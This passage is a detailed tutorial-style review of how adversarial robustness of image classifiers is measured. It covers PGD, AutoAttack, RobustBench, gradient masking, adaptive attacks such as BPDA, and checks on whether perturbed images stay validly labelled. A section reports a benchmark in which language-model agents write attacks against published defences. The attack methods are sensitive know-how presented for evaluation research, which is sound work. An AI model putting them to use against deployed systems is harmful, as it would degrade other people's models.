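The answer is now B, so the attack has succeeded. Once x₁ fell below 1.5, a larger x₂ lowered the score instead of raising it. PGD could adjust for this change because it computed a new gradient. A third step would reach (1, 3), where s = −0.5, the lowest score within the budget.

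FGSM misses the error at every budget, because its single step gives a score of ε² − 2.5ε + 2, which never drops below about 0.44. The smallest change that causes an error is about 0.85, at roughly (1.15, 2.85). PGD does not give this number, because it searches for a high loss anywhere within the budget without minimizing the distance from the original.

### How reliable is PGD?

Real networks have thousands of inputs, so nobody can check by hand whether PGD found the worst point. Mądry and colleagues tested this indirectly. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five examples from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss than PGD.

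This held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model. They had trained it on PGD examples (adversarial training), and its reported robust accuracy was 47.04% at ε = 8/255. Three years later, a stronger set of attacks lowered that to 44.04%.

The conjecture was much less reliable for other people's defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found models on which PGD overstated robustness by tens of percentage points. They blame the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss in particular. An attack with too large a step keeps jumping over the peaks of the loss, and one with too small a step may not travel far enough to reach them. The right size differs between models, so a tester has to tune it, and someone testing their own defence has little incentive to tune the attack well.

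### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. The tester runs the attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the previous ones. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

**Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed region. In a 100-iteration run, the attack checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57 and 70, then more often. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous movement, which keeps the search from changing direction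 abruptly.

**Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss** runs the same search with a loss designed for models whose probabilities are too extreme for cross-entropy to be useful.

The loss mattered more than the step size. On 43 models with L-infinity defences, the best ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD with the same loss lowered this only to 54.00%, while changing the loss to DLR lowered it to 48.53%.

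**FAB** is a minimum-norm attack that approximates the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong class by a flat surface and moves towards it. If m is the correct class's lead and w is the gradient of that lead, the L-infinity distance to the flat surface is m/‖w‖₁. For the two-input classifier at (2, 2), this is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, close to the true distance of 0.85. Moving both inputs down by 0.8 gives (1.2, 1.2), but the answer there is still A because the real boundary curves away. FAB therefore has to repeat the calculation at each new point.

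**Square Attack** needs only black-box access to the model's scores. It tries random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 queries. It is usually weaker than the gradient attacks, but it still works when gradients are useless.

Croce and Hein ran all four attacks on 49 published models without random components. The table shows four of these models, all for CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. The first is Mądry and colleagues' model, and the others are defences by Atzmon, Xiao, Pang and their co-workers.

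| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

The three gradient attacks gave nearly the same result on Mądry's model, so a tester could have used any of them. On Xiao's model, FAB found no errors, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the strongest. Pang's defence looked nearly perfect under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but two other attacks broke it completely. Auto-PGD with DLR was the most dependable, within 12 points of the best attack on every model. The other attacks' largest gaps were 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

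For 48 of the 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of that from a PGD attack with 180 restarts, which takes far more computation. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack, and this is the right way to read it because fixed settings can't suit every model.

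### Why the logits ratio helps with overconfident models

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities, with each class's share proportional to e^z. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, then 1 − p_y and all the other pᵢ are close to 0, and so is the gradient. L-infinity PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it can still use a tiny gradient. But a computer rounds sufficiently small numbers to exactly 0, which has no sign, so the gradient no longer gives the attack a direction.

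The DLR loss avoids this by comparing logits directly:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_π1 is the highest logit and z_π3 the third highest. The numerator is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, so the loss is positive only when the model makes an error. The denominator removes the effect of scale, since multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10 and doesn't change the ratio.

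Suppose a model gives the logits 5, 3 and 1 to three classes, and the first is correct. Multiplying all of its logits by the same positive number never changes any of its answers, but it does change its confidence:

| Logits | 1 − p_y | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.13 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −0.5 |

The usual 32-bit format cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the cross-entropy gradient in the last row rounds to zero. The three models are equally easy to fool, but PGD with cross-entropy would make the last one appear robust.

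Something like this happened with Atzmon's model, where nearly all the entries of the cross-entropy gradient were exactly zero and PGD had little effect. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients make an attack miss errors that are still there.

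AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class at a time. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. If the target were the third-highest class, the numerator would equal the original denominator and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attacker did, so Croce and Hein replace the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. Targeting specific classes lowered one CIFAR-10 defence's accuracy under attack from 48.41% to 35.93%.

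### From attack results to robust accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images on which the attack causes an error. Robust accuracy counts the survivors as a share of all test images, so the two are related by

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

In the guide to their software, Croce and colleagues attack a model on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classifies 46 of them correctly, for a clean accuracy of 92%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy causes errors on 19 of the 46, and Auto-PGD with DLR then causes an error on one more, which leaves 26 classified correctly. The attack success rate is 20/46 = 43.5% and the robust accuracy is 26/50 = 52%. Some papers divide by all the test images or count images that the model already got wrong, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

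An ordinary PGD attack on the same 50 images had left robust accuracy at 58%. The second attack gave a lower figure because it found more errors in the same model.

Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value for the test set, and a stronger attack can lower it. A tester who uses several attacks should count an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. Averaging the attacks' results would mix strong attacks with weak ones. Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the flaws of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

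Formal verification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's study has a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack measured an upper bound of 93.96%, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.64 points. Bounds this close are rare. RobustBench lists a verifiable CIFAR-10 model with bounds of 32.24% and 32.64%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For the most accurate models on the list, testers have only the upper bound.

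### Accuracy as a function of the budget

Robust accuracy at a single ε is one point on a curve. The distance from an image x to the nearest error is r(x), which is zero if the model already gets x wrong. The true robust accuracy at budget ε is then the share of images with r(x) > ε, and plotting it against ε shows how these distances are distributed over the test set. The true curve cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. If a measured curve rises, the attack must have missed errors at the larger budget.

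One of the models in Croce and Hein's study, a randomised classifier called JEM-10, had a clean accuracy of about 91%. Its robust accuracy was 47.97% at ε = 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. Most of the images that resisted attack at 4/255 were therefore misclassified under a slightly larger perturbation, so someone who saw only the 4/255 result could overestimate the model's robustness.

Curves can also cross. The figures below are invented.

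| Robust accuracy (%) at ε = | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 95 | 88 | 75 | 42 | 3 |
| Model D | 86 | 80 | 72 | 55 | 25 |

A benchmark with a budget of 4/255 would rank C first, and one with a budget of 8/255 would rank D first. Neither budget is correct in general. Benchmarks use a value small enough that the correct label should stay the same, though people sometimes misclassify images perturbed within a commonly used budget.

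PGD needs a separate run for each ε. A minimum-norm attack such as FAB estimates r(x) for each image, so one run produces the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. Each estimate is never smaller than r(x), so this curve is also an upper bound.

### RobustBench

By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and Croce and colleagues found it hard to tell which defences worked. For RobustBench, their public leaderboard, they test every submitted model themselves with AutoAttack, assuming the attacker has full white-box access.

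The leaderboard covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. For the two CIFAR datasets, the budgets are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. These allow quite different changes, since an L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR image's 3,072 input values changes each by only about 2.3/255. For ImageNet, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. The leaderboard ranks models separately on common corruptions, where there is no attacker and the score is average accuracy.

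Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradient of the output with respect to the input is generally not zero. A model that rounds its inputs to a few levels, for example, gives a gradient attack nothing to follow.
- The model has no random component. Otherwise the same image can get different answers on different runs, and even the definition of robust accuracy becomes unclear.
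- The model does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because computing gradients through that process is very slow or impractical.

The rules exclude defences that mostly obstruct the attack, but they could also exclude a defence that works. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They prefer reliable numbers for a narrower group of models, and plan to relax the rules if someone develops a standard way to test the rest.

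Each RobustBench entry shows the clean accuracy, the AutoAttack result and the best known robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack result if anyone has found a stronger attack. Using the lower figure can change the ranking. A model with an added component called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but attacks adapted to that component reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench also flags results that may be unreliable, but it had not flagged the higher figure, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a result is reliable.

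On 2 April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so the attacks succeeded on about 21% of the images it had classified correctly. A network with ordinary training on the same list has a slightly higher clean accuracy, 94.78%, but a robust accuracy of zero. Mądry and colleagues' earlier model had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Much of the improvement since then came from bigger networks and more training data, and the top model used 300 million additional synthetic images. Robust accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. On 3 April, the best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list at the same budget had a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

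Croce and Hein's 2020 study included one ImageNet model, tested with perturbations of up to 4/255. Its accuracy on 1,000 images was 63.4% without an attack and 27.6% under attack. By mid-2024 the leaderboard's record for robust accuracy was close to 60%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% under AutoAttack, again after a large increase in model size and data.

These figures may no longer be the best. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 list had no entries from after 2024. As of August 2025, the project's code had last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

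A high place on the L-infinity list is also weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the heaviest simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the other three, which were trained against L-infinity attacks, classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Such training helps on average across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, so fog is an unfavourable case, but the adversarial ranking would mislead someone choosing a model for a foggy road.

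## Why a failed attack may not mean a robust model

When an attack finds no errors, either the model has none within the perturbation budget or the attack missed them, and robust accuracy alone does not show which. For example, Pang's CIFAR-10 defence looked nearly perfect under one version of Auto-PGD and failed completely under another.

Gradient masking is a common reason that attacks miss errors. The model still makes the errors, but its gradients don't help the attack find them. Some defences work mainly by masking gradients, and masking can also arise by accident during training.

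### A rounding step that stops PGD

The linear car classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by +0.01 or −0.01 and gives one photograph of a car a score of 0.5, where any score above zero means "car". Suppose a developer adds a defence that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.02 before the classifier adds up the pixels. The photograph's pixels are already multiples of 0.02, and none is close to black or white, so the score is still 0.5. With an L-infinity budget of 0.02, PGD proceeds as follows:

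1. It picks a random starting point within the budget. The random shifts mostly cancel, so the score moves by only about 0.014.
2. It computes the gradient. A tiny change to a pixel doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero for every pixel.
3. It multiplies the step size by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the image doesn't change.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it runs out of iterations. A restart only gives it another random point.

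PGD therefore finds no error. But darkening every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightening the others by the same amount lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2.0, to −1.5, and the classifier no longer outputs "car".

The rounding gives this photograph some protection. Changes smaller than 0.01 have no effect, whereas without rounding, errors were possible from 0.005. But a change just above 0.01 can move every pixel a full level, which lowers the score by 2.0, twice as much as the same change would without rounding. Photographs with pixel values between the levels may get less protection or none.

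An attacker who knows about the rounding can apply it when computing the score and ignore it when computing the gradient. The gradient then has the right signs, and PGD reaches the worst case in a few steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker could also craft the image on the classifier without rounding, or find the signs by changing one pixel at a time by 0.02 and watching the score. An attack designed for the particular defence under test, such as this use of BPDA, is called an adaptive attack.

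### Randomness, long computations and weak settings

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "shattered gradients" for cases like the rounding step, where part of the model has no usable gradient. Randomised defences cause a different problem. They add fresh noise to the image or the network for each classification, so a gradient computed with one draw of noise may point in a direction that fails on the next. Attackers can respond by averaging the gradient over many draws.

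Randomness also affects the scoring. If a model misclassifies an altered image on 30% of draws, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of counting the image as safe. An attacker who can submit the same image ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one error.

Gradients can also vanish or explode in defences that run a network many times, feeding each output into the next run. If each of 50 runs divides a gradient of 1 by ten, the result is 10⁻⁵⁰, which the usual 32-bit format rounds to zero. If each run multiplies it by ten, the result is too large for the format.

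Other failures come from the attack's settings. With a budget of 8/255, ten PGD steps of 0.5/255 can move a pixel at most 5/255 from its starting point, so the attack may stop before it reaches the worst input. An unsuitable loss, such as cross-entropy on an overconfident model, can have the same effect. When the loss has two parts, the gradient of one can dominate that of the other. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports that Guo and co-workers designed an attack for this problem that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

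Masking can develop unintentionally during training. A network trained on FGSM examples can develop misleading gradients near its training images, so FGSM's single step misses errors that PGD would find. Testing with the same attack used in training is therefore likely to overstate robustness. Li and co-workers found in a 2025 paper, summarised by Talluri, that even TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients with certain batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights.

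### Defences that later attacks broke

The ICLR conference in 2018 had 13 papers on defences against adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues tested the nine that claimed, without a formal proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. Under the conditions each paper had set, their attacks broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to about 0%, and one partially.

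After that, defence papers usually included their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke 13 defences from leading conferences whose developers had all attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all 13. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone always has to tune them to the defence.

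A month later, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack and used it to re-test more than 50 models. Of the 49 models without random components, only 13 had their robustness overestimated by more than 10 percentage points, although Talluri writes that overestimates of this size occurred in most cases. For most of the 49, the original evaluation was somewhat optimistic but still useful.

AutoAttack is strong partly because it runs different kinds of attack. Two attacks can produce the same robust accuracy but fool the model on different images. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 of a set of 100, and another on images 31 to 70. Robust accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but 30% when both are run.

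*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool, but testing some newer defences takes more than a standard attack. Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an incoming image and then runs a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in many small steps. This is meant to remove any adversarial change along with the noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. The attacker has to deal with both the randomness and the long chain of computations.

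According to Talluri, earlier evaluations of purification used approximate gradients through the purification chain and too few random draws. Kassis and co-workers wrote DiffBreak, software that computes the gradients correctly. With correct gradients and enough draws, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the classifier took a majority vote over several cleaned copies of each image. Xiao and co-workers independently reached the same conclusion with their tool, DiffHammer. Both studies tested images, so whether purification works for audio and text is still an open question.

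Privacy researchers have run into a similar problem. In a model inversion attack, an attacker tries to reconstruct private training data, such as a face, from a trained model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) argues that researchers had used fixed attacks with fixed settings to test defences that alter gradients. Simple adaptations of those attacks recovered substantially more private information.

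### The same attack in different libraries

Even a well-chosen attack can fail because of the software that runs it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe AttackBench, which compares implementations of gradient-based attacks. They ran 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AttackBench scores an attack in five steps:

1. Run every attack on the same network with the same query budget. Each forward pass, which computes an output, and each backward pass, which computes a gradient, counts as a query.
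2. Record the best perturbation that each attack finds, not the last one. An attack can find an error and then step past it.
3. Plot robust accuracy against ε for each attack.
4. Take the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each ε. These points form the best known curve.
5. Measure the area between each attack's curve and the best known one, and rescale it so that 1 means no gap. This is the attack's optimality on that network.

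The final score is the average over the networks. An attack with perfect optimality can still miss errors, because optimality is measured against the best known curve, which comes from the same group of attacks. Like any attack result, this curve is an upper bound on robustness, although Cinà and colleagues call it a lower bound.

Auto-PGD was among the best attacks overall, but its score depended heavily on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, it had an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues say that such differences often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Optimality is not a success rate, so these scores don't show how much the ART version would lead a tester to overstate a model's robust accuracy.

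They also found attacks that crashed under particular conditions, some because the code mishandled class labels. Crashes are easier to notice than weak default settings, which produce normal-looking numbers. Formal verification tools can have errors too. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

The fixed query budget makes the comparison fair, but it favours attacks that make progress quickly. Someone evaluating a single defence has no reason to keep to that budget and should allow a slow attack more queries.

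### Turning a checklist into tests

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compiled a checklist from evaluations that had gone wrong. They start from the cryptographic principle that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defence may keep small secrets, such as fresh random numbers, but not its design. They see almost no value in testing a defence only against attackers who don't know that it exists.

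One of the checklist's diagnostic tests is to increase the budget until the attack succeeds on every image. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every image the same plain grey. The model then gives every image the same answer, which is right for at most 10% of a balanced ten-class test set. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero for any model that predicts more than one label. If the measured accuracy is above these limits, the attack is failing.

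Another test is to double the number of steps. If this noticeably lowers robust accuracy, the original run was too short. PGD should also beat FGSM. If many steps do worse than one, the search is probably not working properly. But an unchanged result doesn't prove that the attack worked. PGD on the rounded car classifier gives the same result after 10 steps as after 10,000, because it never moves from its starting point.

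Black-box attacks should not do better than white-box ones, since a white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Xiao's CIFAR-10 defence fails this test, because the black-box Square Attack found more errors on it than any of AutoAttack's three gradient attacks. Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because two attacks can have the same average success rate even if the black-box one succeeds on many images where the white-box one fails.

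They suggest including an attack that uses only the predicted label, because some defences hide or distort the scores. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Such attacks need many more queries. Randomised models often defeat gradient-free attacks, so a failed black-box attack on one of them is not good evidence that it is robust.

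A transfer attack creates adversarial images on a substitute model, which should be as similar as possible to the defended model, and then tries them on the defended one. It never uses the defended model's gradients, so it works well against gradient masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) compares white-box and transfer attacks on an object detector. The white-box attacks caused severe errors while the transferred ones had almost no effect, which the paper takes as evidence against gradient masking. This is some evidence, but transfer can also fail because the substitute is too different, and the study had not yet included query-based attacks or the full AutoAttack.

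Testers can check an attack by running it on a model they know is vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the defence or building a deliberately broken model. If the attack fails there, the problem is in its code or settings. Similarly, for a randomised defence, testers can fix the random values and confirm that the attack succeeds.

The rounded car classifier shows why one test is not enough. The original result is PGD's failure at a budget of 0.02.

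| Test | Result | Warning of masking? |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Still no error | No |
| Try 10,000 images with random noise | No error | No |
| Raise the budget to 0.1 | Still no error | Yes, the curve should fall |
| Reuse an adversarial image from the unrounded classifier | Error | Yes |
| Find the signs by changing one pixel at a time | Error | Yes |

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on the checklist, and that some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues' model, do not meet them all. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise other researchers' habit of treating five common signs of obfuscated gradients as a sufficient test. In networks that rely on injected noise, gradients can be obfuscated without showing those signs.

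### Looking for signs of masking during the attack

A tester can also record what happens at each step of PGD. Durgule (2026) did this in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* with a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. Durgule used three versions of the network, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
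|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

The average loss rose in almost the same way for the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with their very different accuracies at ε = 0.2 and concludes that loss curves don't reliably measure robustness. The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison supports it less than it seems to, because he recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the two networks have nearly the same robust accuracy and similar curves are to be expected.

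He also reports that the networks differ clearly in the number of steps before the first error. That is true of the ordinary network, which usually failed after one step. Under a stronger version of the attack, the other two still correctly classified about 85% and 89% of the images they had originally got right, so the difference between them at this budget must be modest.

The measurements of gradient direction are more useful. At the start of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1, where 1 means the same direction, but only 0.20 in the network trained at 0.2, which was more robust. Gradients that change direction a lot are therefore not enough to show that a model is masking its gradients.

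Talluri's Auto-ART framework tries to detect masking before it runs the main attacks. It looks for a large average gradient, a gap between white-box and black-box results, and gradients that change a lot when the tester adds noise to the image. It reports masking if at least two of the three exceed their thresholds. The detector flagged 11 of 12 configurations with known masking (92%).

That figure probably overstates how well the detector works on new models, because Talluri chose the gradient signal's threshold to reach this rate on the same 12 cases. The signal is also questionable because the rounded car classifier, whose gradient is zero, would get the best possible score, zero. Adding noise would not change that gradient either, so the only signal that could trigger is the gap between white-box and black-box results, which would not be enough for the detector to report masking. Talluri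 acknowledges that the gradient signal is less informative for models with parts that have no usable gradient.

In a separate test on ten RobustBench models, the gradient signal flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy (60.27% and 43.21%). Talluri considers this consistent with unreliable gradients, but the accuracies were measured with AutoAttack, and a low accuracy means that the attack found many errors. The detector may still help decide which models to examine first, but the experiments do not show that an unflagged model is free of masking.

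### Using language models to write the attacks

If every defence needs its own attack, evaluation takes a lot of expert time. Carlini and colleagues note that Athalye and co-workers spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR defences than attacking them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents based on language models can do this work. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial versions of the images within a given budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these falls below half its clean accuracy.

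The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. In the results from July 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. A single agent based on Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Performance on the exercises was a poor guide to performance on real code. An agent based on the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises, almost as many as Opus 4, but only 13% of the real defences. These agents are now more than a year old, so current ones may do considerably better.

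An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* shows where an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 got stuck. Of the 51 real defences, the agent got 31 running in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, and got FGSM working on 13 and PGD on 11. In one case, an agent replaced a component that had no gradient with code that returned the sum of the input pixels, which supplied a gradient but not a useful direction. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

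Half of the Sonnet 3.7 agent's 40 failures came before it had a working version of the defence to attack, so they provide no evidence that those defences are robust.

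## Checking that the correct answer survives the change

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, but a test can also make it look less robust by changing an input so much that the expected answer is no longer correct. Corruption tests and adversarial attacks usually rely on the correct label staying the same. Metamorphic tests rely on it either staying the same or changing in a known way.

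If 10 of 100 perturbed images no longer match their labels, a classifier that identifies all 100 correctly scores only 90%, because the tester counts ten correct answers as errors. It ranks below a classifier that gives the original label every time, which scores 100% despite being wrong about 10 images.

Invalid inputs like these make up a larger share of the reported failures than of the test set. If a classifier is right about the 10 images whose correct label changed but wrong about 9 of the other 90, the tester records 19 failures, 10 of which are false alarms. Checking only the failures is therefore an efficient way to find false alarms, but it misses cases where the model keeps the old label after the correct one has changed and is wrongly marked correct.

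### Fog, synonyms and handwritten digits

Under Koschmieder's law, when βd (the density of the haze times the distance) reaches 6, even the difference between black and white shrinks to 0.25% of the brightness range, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The image file then contains practically no trace of a pedestrian at that distance, even though the label is still "pedestrian".

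Some changes that look harsh leave the object recognisable, so testers need to check whether people can still identify it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports such a check for images covered with geometric masks, using a mask setting that had caused many errors in some models. Six people sorted the images into ten classes, with 25 images at each difficulty level. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level, so the objects were probably still recognisable in most of the masked images that the models got wrong.

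Replacing a word with a synonym may preserve the correct answer for one text task but not for another. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* gives the example of replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review. The label "positive" is still correct after this change, but a four-star rating might not be.

An attack can turn one digit into another without exceeding its budget. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits to find the closest match, then altered the test digit using the difference between it and that match. They also altered some digits by hand. They counted an alteration as successful if more than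 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new digit.

| L-infinity budget | New label, automatic method | New label, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tried these digits on a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificate was mathematically correct, because it guaranteed only that the model would keep giving the original label.

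This affects other MNIST results too. One model in Croce and Hein's study has a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. If changes within that budget lead people to relabel 21% of digits, a model that always agreed with people could have a robust accuracy of at most 79%. The verified model must therefore disagree with people about altered versions of at least 14% of the test digits, give or take about 8 points of sampling error.

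### What people see in attacked CIFAR-10 images

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for invalid images in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 test at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used their own model, which topped the leaderboard and which AutoAttack had fooled on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth participant. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Under this rule, GPT-4's answers could reduce the number of invalid images but not increase it.

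Of the images that fooled the model, 727 (27.7%) were invalid. These made up 7.3% of the whole test set. On 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people made the same wrong choice. The others no longer showed a clear object.

| Accuracy | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimates of human accuracy assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, which nobody checked. On the 2,629 images people did label, their average accuracy was about 64%. This was 25% lower than on the clean versions, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean images too. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack. The average person's estimated accuracy is 9.5 percentage points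 below a perfect score, and the attack probably accounts for about 6 of those points.

On this evidence, a model that classified these images as people do would score about 90% to 93% on the leaderboard's test. The lower figure is the average person's estimated accuracy, and the higher one is the share of images that remained valid. By this estimate, the top model, which scores 26 points below 100%, is 17 to 19 points below human performance.

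A model could still score above this ceiling by keeping labels that people would change. The ceiling also depends on which model is attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and co-workers, who found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. Invalid images may therefore become more common as models improve, and the 727 found here cannot serve as a fixed list to remove for every model. The 79.49% figure may also overstate this model's accuracy, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among its failures. Its 7,371 successes may include images on which it kept a label that no longer fitted.

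They also fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the model and the amount and quality of its training data. These suggest that accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and ideal synthetic data. The researchers note that this is close to their estimate for humans. The match is weak support, since the prediction lies far beyond any model they trained and depends on which fitted law is used. Their formula for converting loss to accuracy gives 90% for one law but 87% for another.

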